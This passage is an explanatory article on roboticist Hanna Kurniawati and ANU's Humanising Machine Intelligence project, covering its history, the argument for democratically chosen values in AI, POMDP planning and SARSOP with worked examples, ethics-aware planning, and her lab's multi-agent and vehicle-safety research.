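# Hanna Kurniawati and the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University

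## What was the Humanising Machine Intelligence project, and what was Kurniawati's part in it?

Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) was a research project at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra on the ethics and design of artificial intelligence. It brought together computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists, and lawyers joined a little later. The philosopher Seth Lazar led it in its first years. ANU paid for it under its Grand Challenges scheme, which funds researchers from different disciplines to work together on a large public problem. Hanna Kurniawati, a roboticist who came to ANU in 2019, became one of its deputy leads.

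Kurniawati works on planning under uncertainty, which concerns how a machine should choose what to do when it cannot be sure what its actions will bring about, whether its sensors are right, or what state the world is in. She grew up in Indonesia, took a computer science degree at the University of Indonesia in 2001 and wrote her doctorate on robot motion planning at the National University of Singapore. She then worked at the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology, and joined the University of Queensland in 2012. According to *Robot co-pilots to make helicopter rescue faster, safer*, an ANU profile written after Kurniawati had won two research grants, she was recruited to ANU by the computer scientist Sylvie Thiébaux, who had met her at the Dagstuhl computer science centre in Germany and asked whether she would be interested in the university's Computer Science Futures Fellowship.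 That fellowship and a second one from ANU allowed her to set up a robotics laboratory and keep a staff. She started as a senior lecturer and is now a professor. Since March 2023 she has also held a chair in system autonomy from SmartSat CRC, an Australian space research centre, according to her Robust Decision-making and Learning Lab.

### From pitch night to launch

HMI began slightly before Kurniawati joined ANU. On 19 September 2018, four teams pitched for a single Grand Challenges grant. The HMI team, whose computer scientists included Robert Williamson, went first. A blogger who attended thought the idea had some overlap with ANU's existing 3A Institute (Higher Education Whisperer, *Humanising Machine Intelligence*, 2018). The team had evidently won by 3 October, the date on the School of Philosophy's page about HMI (Australian National University, *2018 Grand Challenge*, 2018).

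HMI had started hiring by 20 December 2018, when the Australian National University's advertisement *Research Fellow* invited applications for up to eight research posts, three of them in the School of Philosophy. Three more were in computer science, according to *Multiple positions*, which Thiebaux (2019) sent to a mailing list for AI researchers in January. The contracts ran for three years and could be extended to five if the project passed a review.

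Both notices divided the work into three parts. "Discovery" meant finding out where heavy reliance on machine intelligence creates social risks and opportunities. "Foundations" meant working on the theoretical questions that stand in the way of ethical machines, and "Design" meant building ethical algorithms with industry and government. The plan included robots from the beginning. The December advertisement listed self-driving vehicles, autonomous weapons and companion robots as the first wave of fully autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions without a person deciding each one. It said such systems "must be able to make morally-loaded decisions by themselves".

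The project then launched publicly on 9 August 2019 in Manning Clark Hall. The Australian National University's vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, opened the evening, and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Santa Clara University and Google, gave the keynote. Her lecture conflicted with the advertisement. According to the project's summary, she argued that people should stop trying to build technology that does moral reasoning for them and should support technology that makes them better moral agents.

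The Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) team took that seriously but kept its original plan. Lazar and Claire Benn directed a partner project on whether people who hand moral decisions to machines lose the skill of making them, a worry they took partly from Vallor's earlier work. Their proposal, *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that automated systems fail on hard, unfamiliar cases, and that people learn to handle such cases by practising on the easy ones the machine has taken over. Yet it described HMI's "central task" as the technical challenge of designing moral AI. Kurniawati was not among the five investigators on the moral-skill project.

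ANU put more than A$1.5 million a year into HMI for at least three years, or more than A$4.5 million in total, according to the university's *Humanising Machine Intelligence project launches at ANU*. Most of it was probably spent on staff, since eight fellows at the lower of the two grades on offer would have cost roughly A$0.9 million to A$1 million a year, including superannuation.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), a notice for a talk about the project, gives 2018 as the founding date, while HMI itself has used 2019. Either date is reasonable, because the team won its funding in 2018, then appointed its fellows and launched in 2019.

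### Why the values should be democratic

Lazar set out the reasoning behind the project at the launch, where he called AI "a decision technology". A system of this kind has a picture of the world and a set of goals, and people supply both. The picture comes from data that somebody has gathered and selected, so if injustice has shaped the data, the system can reproduce it. The goals reflect somebody's priorities. If designers give no thought to values, their indifference shows up later in side effects nobody considered. HMI wrote in a mission statement, printed with the Australian National University's *HMI Project Public Lecture at ANU*, that machine intelligence "cannot be morally neutral". Some values will end up in the system whatever its designers intend, so the open questions are which values those will be and who will choose them.

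ANU had announced the project as a way of designing "Australian values" into AI. Lazar acknowledged that Australians do not share one set of values, but said they settle their many moral disagreements through voting, deliberation, public discussion, press scrutiny and review. He thought the values in machines should be decided the same way, which is what he meant by calling them democratically legitimate.

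Legitimacy in this sense differs from justice. In a 2020 call for doctoral students, Humanising Machine Intelligence explained that power is just if it does the right things, and legitimate if it also responds appropriately to the will of the people subject to it. A welfare agency's algorithm might pay the right families and still lack legitimacy if the families had no say in its rules and no way to contest them.

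The first half of this argument is more secure, because a system with goals embodies someone's priorities almost by definition. It does not follow that a democracy must choose those priorities. Lazar's conclusion also requires that the system exercise power over people who disagree about how to use that power. A welfare agency or a large social media platform plainly exercises such power. It is less obvious that a robot inspecting an oil rig does, and there the owner's priorities and ordinary safety law might seem to be enough.

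HMI had made a similar distinction in 2019, when the Australian government consulted on a draft ethics framework for AI. In *Comments on “Artificial Intelligence”*, HMI and the Australian Academy of Science urged the government to regulate particular uses of AI rather than algorithms as such. They argued that nobody would certify combustion engines in general, since one may power a leaf blower and another a tank. They wanted the government to classify uses by what is at stake, how far the system acts without human intervention, and whom it acts for. For example, someone using a dating app may discriminate as they please, a company has much less leeway, and a state plausibly has none.

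The amount of human control mattered because the laws and norms that already bind people still apply when a system's operator makes the final decision. They conceded that even this distinction is blurry, since a person always decides to deploy the system. They also criticised the draft's list of principles for telling AI both to produce net benefits, which implies that some harm is acceptable, and to do no harm.

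It is also difficult in practice to turn the laws and arguments that public debate produces into something a robot can compute with. Lazar acknowledged this at the launch, saying that people have to understand their own values first and then represent them in a form a computer can act on. Much of that second task falls to people who, like Kurniawati, design the algorithms that machines use to make decisions.

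### The team and its leaders

By August 2020 HMI had ten chief investigators (the Australian term for researchers who share formal responsibility for a project), nine research fellows and three doctoral students. They met weekly, alternating between a public seminar called Data, AI and Society and working groups on four themes:

- Automating Governance/Governing Automation, on how states and technology platforms use data and AI to exercise power.
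- Personalisation, on tailored news feeds, advertisements and prices.
- Algorithmic Ethics, on building moral considerations into systems that act without human intervention. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *All Updates* gives care robots and autonomous vehicles as examples.
- Human-AI Interaction, on the biases people bring to automated systems and on how working with such systems changes them.

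Lexing Xie, a computer scientist who had been a chief investigator from the start, took over the leadership from Lazar, though the exact date is unclear. The Australian National University named Xie as "HMI Project Lead" in an advertisement for two fellows to work with Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national research agency. The web page is wrongly dated 2010, but a line about doctoral places for 2021–2022 suggests it went up around 2021. By then Lazar was setting up his own lab, Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory, which was due to open in January 2022. In *Research Fellow*, a December 2021 advertisement for a political philosopher, the university described HMI as the wider network around that lab. Lazar was still the contact for HMI's recruitment that month, so the handover may have been gradual.

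Xie was certainly director by the spring of 2023, when the University of Texas at Austin said HMI had more than 40 academic staff, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. The 2020 figures total 22. The project had grown, but part of the difference may come from looser counting, since the 2023 figure includes faculty in general and the 2020 figures include only chief investigators.

It is unclear whether HMI still exists. As of November 2025, the newest item on its *News* page was about a December 2023 workshop to celebrate the project's achievements and consider its future. That timing fits the original plan, since a fellow who started in mid-2019 and got the full five years would have finished in mid-2024. However, one computing group at the Australian National University still described itself on its web page in August 2026 as a core partner in HMI's work, though such pages often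 go years without revision. No announcement of a closure has surfaced. Most likely, the funded project has ended and its name is still used loosely for collaboration across the university.

### Kurniawati's role

Kurniawati was not one of the founders. The December 2018 advertisement and Thiébaux's notice of January 2019 name the same ten chief investigators:

| Discipline | Chief investigators, December 2018 and January 2019 |
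|---|---|
| Philosophy | Seth Lazar, Colin Klein, Katie Steele |
| Computer science | Marcus Hutter, Sylvie Thiébaux, Robert Williamson, Lexing Xie |
| Sociology | Jenny Davis |
| Economics | Idione Meneghel |
| Political science | Toni Erskine |

HMI still had ten chief investigators in August 2020, but it now listed law among their fields and no longer mentioned economics. The membership had therefore probably changed, and Kurniawati could have joined then. However, HMI did not name the investigators that time, and no later dated list of them has turned up, so it is unknown whether she ever held the title.

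ANU credits Kurniawati's move to Canberra to the Computer Science Futures Fellowship. There is no sign that HMI funded the fellowship or otherwise brought her there, although Thiébaux was recruiting computer scientists for the project the year Kurniawati arrived.

The earliest dated record of her in the project is from April 2021, when she was the contact for a new HMI research fellow in the School of Computing. She was on the project's executive by the end of that year, according to the Australian National University's *Research Fellow, Humanising Machine Intelligence Project*, an advertisement that closed on 4 January 2022. It lists the "project executive team" as Lazar, Davis, Xie, Kurniawati and Erskine. One of the five would supervise the successful applicant on the executive's behalf, and the applicant would work in that person's school. The advertisement is the best evidence of her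 formal standing, because the university wrote it at the time and for a practical purpose.

The title of deputy lead comes from later biographies. Kurniawati writes on her staff page that she "was a deputy lead" of HMI, and SmartSat CRC's *Professor Hanna Kurniawati* has nearly the same sentence. The second page probably derives from the first, or both from one biography she supplied, so they hardly count as independent confirmation. The claim is consistent with her place on a five-person executive, though. The wording "a deputy lead" means there may have been other deputies. Neither page gives dates or duties, or makes clear whether she served under Lazar, Xie or both.

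HMI also seems to have been a small part of her work. ANU's long account of her career, written after July 2021 and so around the time she sat on the executive, covers her helicopter and inspection projects in detail but does not mention HMI. The shorter profile in ANU's *Hanna Kurniawati* does not mention it either.

Kurniawati's day-to-day work has to be inferred from a research fellowship she advertised in April 2021. The fellow would spend two years at the Australian National University working on new methods of decision-making and learning for "robust and strategically empathetic robots", in close collaboration with HMI members from other disciplines. Applicants needed a background in at least one of several technical fields, including planning under uncertainty, planning for several agents, robust control and algorithmic game theory. Experience with a physical robot was a plus. The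 advertisement, on a philosophy jobs site, listed formal reasoning relevant to robotics as the specialism, and normative philosophy and philosophy of science as further areas of competence. It described probabilistic decision-making as the expertise that HMI's computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists already shared.

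## How can a robot that plans under uncertainty take ethical concerns into account?

Kurniawati spoke about ethics in *Better behaving bots*, an article that the ANU School of Computing published on 23 July 2021, three months after she advertised for help with "strategically empathetic" robots. She distinguished between a robot that behaves ethically and one that people develop ethically, and described taking account of others' concerns as a first step towards empathy.

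The two kinds of ethics don't always go together. A company could treat its workers well, respect privacy and test carefully, and still sell a delivery robot that barges through crowds. Kurniawati's remark about empathy sets a modest standard, since a robot can meet it without feeling anything, as long as what happens to other people affects what the robot does. The kind of planning she works on has a few specific places where effects on other people can be taken into account.

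### The model behind the planner

Kurniawati's main tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical model of planning with uncertain actions and incomplete observations. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up an oil container without knowing how full it is. A nearly empty container may fall over when the robot grips it from the side. Another of her examples is a robot working with a person whose intentions it does not know.

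A POMDP has seven parts:

- a set of states, S, which describe the robot and its surroundings
- a set of actions, A
- a set of observations, O, which the robot's sensors may return
- transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- observation probabilities, Z(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o on arriving in s′ after action a
- a reward function, R(s, a), the numbers that tell the planner how good or bad each action is in each state
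- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total finite when the task has no end.

The robot never learns the state for certain. It works instead from a belief, b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = η · Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum predicts where the action has probably led. Z then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation, and η rescales the results so that they add up to one. A policy is a rule that says which action to take for each belief, and the best policy earns the highest expected total of discounted reward. Its value, V, satisfies

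V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

where R(b, a) is the reward averaged over the belief. Because V(b′) depends on what the robot will have learned by then, the equation gives information a value. A robot may slow down or take a second measurement simply because it will choose better afterwards, without a separate rule telling it to be careful.

### A person in the corridor

A small example, which is not Kurniawati's, illustrates how this works. A robot has to get past a corridor, and there is a 0.2 probability that somebody is in it. Going through gives a reward of 10 if the corridor is clear and a penalty of H if it is not. A detour always gives a reward of 4. The robot may also look once before choosing, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly shows whether somebody is there 90% of the time. The task is short enough to ignore discounting.

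Suppose the robot looks and the sensor reports a clear corridor. The probability that somebody is there and the sensor misses them is 0.02 (0.2 × 0.1), and the probability that nobody is there and the sensor is right is 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). Dividing 0.02 by the total of 0.74 gives the new belief, a 2.7% chance that the corridor is occupied. If the sensor reports a person, the chance rises to 69%, and the robot should take the detour.

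| Plan | Expected reward | With H = 100 | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight through | 8 − 0.2H | −12 | 20% |
| Take the detour | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Look, then go only if the sensor reports a clear corridor | 7.24 − 0.02H | 5.24 | 2% |

The robot should walk straight in if H is below about 4.2, look first if H is between about 4.2 and 162, and take the detour if H is higher.

The other person's concerns enter this problem in three places. Their presence is part of the state, the look is a way of finding out about them, and H is the weight given to their safety. The planner handles the first two well, but the mathematics doesn't determine H, so someone has to choose it during development. Values of 3, 100 and 200 would produce three very different robots with the same sensor and algorithm. How ethically the robot behaves therefore depends partly on that choice, and Lazar's question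 about who should choose a machine's values applies to it.

### Why exact planning is so hard, and what SARSOP does

The corridor has two states, so one number describes the belief. A robot on a ten-by-ten grid has a hundred possible positions and needs a probability for each. The planner has to find a good action for every point in the continuous space of possible beliefs, and the possible futures multiply as it plans further ahead.

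Exact solvers store the value of a policy as a set of vectors, each listing one plan's value in every state. In the worst case, the number of vectors for each extra step is the previous number raised to the power of the number of observations, then multiplied by the number of actions (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*). The corridor example has three actions and two sensor readings, so it could need 3 vectors for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Solvers can discard vectors that are never the best choice, but exact methods still suit only problems with up to a few dozen states.

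Finding an optimal POMDP policy is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Changing the model would not necessarily help. Kurniawati points out that even planning the motion of a single point in three dimensions is PSPACE-hard when control and position are uncertain.

SARSOP (Successive Approximations of the Reachable Space under Optimal Policies), the algorithm for which Kurniawati is best known, finds approximate solutions by concentrating on the beliefs a robot could reach by acting optimally. Hsu, Lee and Rong presented the name and the basic idea in *Accelerating Point-Based POMDP Algorithms through Successive Approximations of the Optimal Reachable Space* (2006). Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee published the better-known version in *SARSOP* (2008), when Kurniawati was a postdoctoral fellow at the National University of Singapore.

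Earlier solvers already sampled only beliefs that the robot could reach from its starting point, rather than covering the whole belief space. Many of those beliefs follow from poor actions, however, so SARSOP tries to sample only beliefs that the robot could reach while acting well. But nobody knows which beliefs those are until the problem is solved. Kurniawati and colleagues started from a 2007 analysis by Hsu, Lee and Rong, which showed that finding a near-optimal solution remains hard even when there are few relevant beliefs, but becomes much easier given a good set of points that covers them.

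SARSOP therefore improves its guess about the relevant beliefs as it goes. It builds a tree of beliefs from the starting point and keeps a lower and an upper bound on what each belief is worth. It then repeats three steps:

1. It follows a path down the tree, choosing the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty about the starting belief's value.
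2. It works back up the path, using what it found to improve the earlier estimates.
3. It cuts off any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound, along with everything that follows from it.

In the corridor with H = 100, going straight through is worth −12 and the detour is worth 4, so the planner can permanently drop the first option. The 2008 version also uses information from the whole tree to decide when a path is deep enough, and it searches deeper where similar beliefs have turned out to be valuable. The earlier version compared bounds only at individual beliefs.

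Which options the planner ignores depends on the reward function. If H were 3, walking straight in would be worth 7.4 and looking first 7.18, so tight bounds would lead the algorithm to stop considering looking first. A planner that efficiently ignores bad options will also ignore considerate ones if somebody has set the reward values badly.

Kurniawati and colleagues tested SARSOP in simulation against HSVI2, then one of the fastest solvers, on an ordinary PC with a two-hour limit for each task. The times below are for reaching about the same reward.

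| Task | States | SARSOP | HSVI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 72 s | 720 s |
| Grasping a block | 1,253 | 8 s | 60 s |
| Exploration with an uncertain map | 15,517 | 5,400 s | Not reached in 7,200 s |
| Rock Sample (finding valuable rocks) | 12,545 | 400 s | 250 s |
| Tag (chasing a moving target) | 870 | 6 s | Not reached in 7,200 s |
| Home care | 5,408 | 960 s | 2,880 s |

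HSVI2 did better on Rock Sample because it used a shortcut that works well when the robot knows its own position exactly. These 2008 results were a large advance at the time. In 2003, the first solver of this family to handle Tag had taken about 50 hours, though on older hardware. Since 2008, researchers have developed planners for much larger problems, many of which work out only the next action while the robot is running.

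The home-care task comes closest to Kurniawati's later remarks. A robot follows an elderly man around his home and earns a reward if it reaches him in time after he presses a call button. It also tries to move as little as possible to save power. The model includes his movements and his need for help, but has no term for whether he minds being followed. A designer could add one, but would first have to notice that he might mind and decide how much that matters compared with arriving late.

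A week before *Better behaving bots* appeared, the 2008 paper won Robotics: Science and Systems' *Test of Time Award* (2021), which goes to high-impact papers at least ten years old. Hsu told NUS Computing (2021) that solving POMDPs efficiently had seemed hopeless when the work began. He said the work had opened up areas including self-driving cars, aircraft collision avoidance and robot grasping, and he thought the most exciting use was now understanding what people intend when they work with robots.

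### What a moral theory for planners would need

The Algorithmic Ethics theme of Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) was about the part of the problem that SARSOP does not solve. In its 2020 call for doctoral students, HMI asked how to make autonomous systems "robustly choose for the better". Its researchers were studying robots, vehicles, planning algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

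They admitted that although AI had a developed theory of sequential decisions, in which each choice affects later ones, there was "no sequential moral decision theory" to match it. They also wanted to know whether designers should aim at moral truth or give due weight to disagreement, and whether machines should meet a higher standard than people in the same situation. Any answer would have to be usable by planning and learning software and feasible to compute, and somebody would have to verify that the finished system complied with it.

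The robot's trips along the corridor matter morally as a sequence because small risks accumulate. Suppose a safety rule limits the chance of harm to 1% on each trip. If the trips are independent, a robot that takes the full 1% risk every time has a 63% chance of hurting somebody at least once in a hundred trips. The rule might instead limit the risk over a day, the robot's working life or a whole fleet, and these limits would permit very different behaviour.

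Discounting raises a similar problem. Hsu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 in all their test problems, which is ordinary for a benchmark. With that factor, an injury fifty steps from now counts about 8% as much as the same injury today. It is hard to think of a moral reason for this, and a designer who chose the number for mathematical convenience may not have noticed that it was also a moral choice.

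### Can expected reward capture duties and disagreement?

Planners like SARSOP maximise expected reward, and critics doubt that a single number can represent duties or moral disagreement. The replies below come from other researchers or from the corridor example, not from Kurniawati.

The objection about duties is partly wrong. Rewards attach to actions as well as states, so a designer can penalise lying or entering a private room whatever the consequences. But a large enough reward can still outweigh such a penalty. If getting through a clear corridor earned 250 instead of 10, with nothing else changed, the robot's best plan would be to walk straight in without looking, even with H at 100. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people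 believe.

One alternative is a hard constraint, which rules out some policies before the planner compares rewards. A 1% cap on the chance of harm would forbid "look, then go", which carries a 2% chance, and leave the detour. The detour scores 1.24 points lower at H = 100, and no increase in the reward for speed would change the result. A cap also lets a hospital debate an acceptable risk of collision without deciding how many points to deduct for an injury.

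A cap on risk can have the odd effect of favouring a random choice. If the robot tosses a coin between the detour and "look, then go", the overall risk falls to exactly 1% and the robot earns 4.62 on average, more than it would from the detour. But a person it hit might object that the decision was left to chance. Kolker and colleagues exclude randomised policies from their method, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

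Letting the robot look twice works better. If the two errors are independent and the robot goes only after two clear readings, the risk falls to 0.2% and the expected reward rises to 5.94. If the same thing, such as a glass door, causes both errors, the second look adds little. Someone still has to choose the 1% limit, and a constraint can leave no permissible policy, a weakness Kolker and colleagues point out in the existing Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems framework.

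Constraints do not settle moral disagreement either, since people who disagree about H will probably disagree about the cap. Kolker and colleagues address this by giving the planner several moral theories. Each can use its own kind of information, such as total welfare for a utilitarian theory or, for a strict rule against stealing, whether a plan breaks it. The people responsible for the system, who may include its owners, regulators and those it affects, can rank the theories or treat them as equal.

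The planner then compares policies by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each way a policy might turn out, it checks whether somebody looking back could fairly object. Under a given theory, an objection succeeds only if another policy could have led to a better outcome and was also the better bet in advance, so bad luck alone doesn't justify an objection. The planner adds up the probabilities of successful objections across the theories and picks the policy with the lowest total. A higher-ranked theory can block objections from those below it.

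Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In a simple version, waiting gives him a 16% chance of surviving until his delivery arrives. Stealing gives a 60% chance that both live, but may kill either or both of them. When utilitarianism and a ban on stealing are ranked equally, waiting scores 0.84 and stealing scores 1.0. Lower scores are better, so Hal waits.

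A longer version gave the opposite result. In it, waiting was almost certainly fatal, and the planner treated Hal's welfare and Carla's as separate theories. When the two ranked equally, Hal stole the insulin. He still stole it after the researchers added the ban on stealing, although the objection score rose from 0.109 to 0.237. When Carla's welfare ranked first, he stayed at home. When the researchers replaced the ban with a rule that allowed stealing with compensation, he left as much money as he could. The score was then 0.147, but that run also ranked Carla's welfare below the other theories, so the difference from 0.237 may not be due only to the new rule.

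This answers part of the objection, because a duty no longer has to be expressed as a number and disagreement stays visible in the result. But Hal could still break the ban when it ranked equally with the other theories, so a designer who wants a strict prohibition has to rank it above them.

The scoring is also flawed because it measures how likely an objection is but not how serious it is. In the corridor example with H at 100, if utilitarianism and a duty not to hit anyone are ranked equally, "look, then go" scores 0.02, because the duty supports an objection only when the robot hits somebody. The detour scores 1.0, because a utilitarian can always object that looking first had a better expected outcome. A certain but trivial loss therefore counts fifty times as much as a small chance of running someone over. Ranking the duty first fixes this case, since the detour then scores zero.

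The method is also far from handling the kind of problem Kurniawati studies. It assumes that the machine's current state is always known and that only what happens next is uncertain. The corridor is simple enough to work out by hand, but most robot problems have many more hidden states and observations. The longer insulin problem had just 286 combinations of state and time, and the search had to examine about 84% of them. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory required to grow exponentially, and recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

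Planning with several ethical theories is difficult partly because SARSOP's main shortcut, dropping an action as soon as another is clearly better, relies on a single scale of value. An action that looks poor to a utilitarian may be the only one a strict duty allows, so the planner has to keep every policy that no other policy beats under every theory. Kolker and colleagues adapted a search method for this from work by Dillon Chen, Felipe Trevizan and Sylvie Thiébaux, a founding investigator of HMI. Extending it to robots that are unsure of their own state would mean keeping track of all those policies across a continuous space of beliefs.

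## What research and public events came out of the work?

From 2022 to 2025, Kurniawati's laboratory published a series of papers on predicting what other agents will do, its closest work to her 2021 remark about the concerns of others. Its publications show no attempt to build planners that weigh several moral theories. Two other projects, a robotic co-pilot for rescue helicopters and a way of ranking self-driving cars by safety, were under way by 2021.

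Little connects any of this to HMI. In *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning*, Schwartz and Kurniawati (2023) acknowledge a government scholarship and the ANU Futures Scheme. The paper on self-driving cars acknowledges the Futures Scheme, SmartSat CRC and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. Neither paper credits HMI. Whether HMI helped fund the 2022 and 2025 papers is unconfirmed.

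As of December 2025, the Robust Decision-making and Learning Lab's publication list has no paper written with one of HMI's philosophers. But the list is incomplete, since it leaves out *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023), a longer version of the 2023 paper. Marcus Hutter was one of HMI's ten original chief investigators, but he is a computer scientist. He and Kurniawati also both advised Jonathon Schwartz on his doctorate, which is enough to explain the collaboration.

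### Predicting what other agents will do

An ordinary POMDP treats other people as part of the environment. It may include the chance that a pedestrian steps left, but not what the pedestrian has seen or expects the robot to do. An interactive POMDP includes both. Since the pedestrian may also be predicting the robot, the robot models a person who models the robot, and so on to a fixed depth. Each extra level adds more planning problems inside the first one, which for years limited the approach to fairly small examples.

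In 2022 Schwartz, Ruijia Zhou and Kurniawati introduced a faster method, Interactive Nested Tree Monte-Carlo Planning. Earlier solvers tried to cover every possibility. The new one works out only the best next action from the robot's current belief, as Schwartz (2023), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems*, explains. In outline, it works like this:

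1. The planner keeps a separate search tree for each level of reasoning. Each tree holds an approximately optimal policy for an agent that reasons at that level.
2. It draws a possible situation from its current belief and simulates what might happen next. The top tree supplies the robot's actions, and the tree one level down supplies the other agent's.
3. It repeats this many times, updating its estimate of how good each action is. Most of the effort goes into the parts of the other agent's tree that matter given what the robot currently believes.
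4. The robot takes the best action, makes an observation, updates its belief and starts again.

The code that Schwartz published as *i-ntmcp* includes two chase problems for testing. Runner-Chaser is played on grids of three sizes, and in Pursuit-Evasion an evader tries to reach a safe place without the pursuer seeing it. The method found substantially better policies than I-POMDP Lite, one of the fastest solvers of its kind at the time, and was up to about 50 times faster. It also handled a problem with over 88,000 states and allowed much deeper levels of reasoning. Its main weakness is that it assumes the other agent reasons at one particular level, which a robot would rarely know about a stranger.

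The two 2023 papers dropped the nesting. The planner starts with a list of types, each a complete rule for how an agent behaves, and infers from experience which type the other agent is. *POSGGym* (Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who may be aggressive or cautious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aggressive driver speeds into a junction 80% of the time and a cautious one 10%. If the planner starts with even odds and detects the other car speeding in, the probability that the driver is aggressive rises to 89% (0.8 ÷ 0.9).

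Searching through all the futures that each type makes possible is harder than updating the odds, so Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter first do some preparation that takes little computation. They play the available policies against one another in 1,000 simulated games per pairing and record the average score, U. During planning, the search favours policies that did well against the types that now seem likely. The weight on policy π against type j is proportional to exp(U(π, j)/τ), so a lower τ favours the top scorer more strongly. They mostly used a τ of 0.25, at which a policy that scores 1 gets 88% of the weight when the only alternative scores 0.5.

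Schwartz and colleagues tested this on a driving problem, on Pursuit-Evasion and on Predator-Prey, where several predators must cooperate to catch anything. The largest version had four agents and about 10¹⁴ states. Given equal planning time, the method beat an adapted version of the best existing planner on every problem. With 20 seconds to plan each move, it searched about 13 steps ahead, compared with about five for the other planner. It also assigned more probability to the correct type as each game went on.

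The other agents in these tests were neural networks, and the right one was always on the planner's list. Schwartz's proof that the method eventually finds the best policy has the same condition. He writes in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Scalable Planning in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Environments*, that the result holds if the model of the other agents is accurate.

POSGGym, a free software library with 14 test problems and a set of ready-made agents, lets researchers drop that condition. They can give a planner a model that differs from the world it acts in, or pair it with agents it has not encountered before. Schwartz and colleagues used the library to study planners that also use reinforcement learning. The combination could outperform planning or learning alone when the model of the other agents was right, but in their set-up it could do worse when the model was wrong. This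 is a serious limitation for robots that work around people, since nobody has a complete list of the ways people behave.

### Why prediction is not concern

Kurniawati's first step towards empathy was to take account of other people's concerns, and these papers cover about half of that step. To avoid frightening or obstructing someone, a robot needs some idea of what that person will do. But even with that prediction, whether the person's interests count still depends on the reward function, as it did in the corridor.

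The 2025 paper describes its subject as the control of "a single self-interested agent", and gives a robot that must operate around humans as an example. Hoang and Low introduced I-POMDP Lite in *Interactive POMDP Lite*, whose full title includes the phrase "Predict and Exploit Intentions". "Self-interested" here means that the agent maximises its own reward, which a designer can define to include other people's welfare. The agents share a goal in Predator-Prey, but in Pursuit-Evasion one side's gain is the other's loss, so a better model of the opponent helps an agent defeat it.

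The two drivers show how much prediction and concern can differ. Suppose a self-driving car can pull out in front of another vehicle. It gains 3 points for the time saved if the other driver brakes, loses 100 if they crash, and scores zero if it waits. A cautious driver brakes 99% of the time, so pulling out scores 1.97 points on average. An aggressive driver brakes half the time, so the average is −48.5. The car should therefore pull out once it is about 96% sure that the driver is cautious. Starting from even odds and using the junction figures above, it reaches that level after seeing the driver slow down three times.

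So the car gives way to the aggressive driver and cuts in front of the considerate one because it predicts their behaviour well. To change that, somebody has to add the other driver's losses to the car's reward. If the cautious driver loses 5 points by braking hard, the car will wait once the designer counts more than about 40% of that loss.

### The helicopter co-pilot

The co-pilot project would have applied this kind of modelling to a real person. In July 2021 the Australian Research Council awarded it A$497,630 under a scheme for partnerships with industry, with Safran Electronics and Defense Australasia as the partner. Kurniawati's team included Sylvie Thiébaux, Felipe Trevizan and Tom Gedeon.

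Rescue helicopters usually fly without a human co-pilot because they need the room for medical staff and equipment. They also fly in storms and bushfires that would ground a commercial flight. The Australian National University cites a 2005 study in *The Medical Journal of Australia*, which put the accident rate on emergency medical helicopter missions at 28 times that of commercial aircraft. The software would suggest routes and manoeuvres. Kurniawati hoped it would adapt to the pilot, because a tired pilot may no longer manage precise flying after hours of searching, and some pilots are more comfortable with risk than others.

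Adapting to fatigue mostly means predicting when the pilot's control is likely to be less precise and leaving wider margins. The pilot's attitude to risk, however, affects what the planner should aim for. A pilot who is happy to land on a steep slope is also accepting that risk for the patient and the crew, who may feel differently, so a co-pilot that followed the pilot's preferences closely could put them at more risk than they would accept.

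The project began with a chance visit in 2019, when Christophe Guettier, a Safran programme manager, came to Canberra from France and a member of ANU's industry team arranged for him to meet several researchers that afternoon. The first grant application failed in 2020, so Safran paid for the early work until the second one succeeded. HMI had no evident part in this, although Thiébaux belonged to both teams.

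It is unclear what the project delivered. The Robust Decision-making and Learning Lab announced the collaboration in February 2022, but no public account of a finished co-pilot or of trials with pilots has appeared. No paper title on the lab's list mentions helicopters, but several of the papers are about general planning methods that a co-pilot would need, so the grant may well have funded some of them.

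### Testing cars with a determined pedestrian

The laboratory uses the same mathematics to test self-driving cars. Standard safety ratings come from the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which tests automatic braking by moving a dummy pedestrian into the car's path in the same way whatever the car does. Kurniawati's group replaced the dummy with a simulated adversary that plans its movements so that the car will hit it. *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which presented an early version of the idea, called the adversary's paths "kamikaze trajectories".

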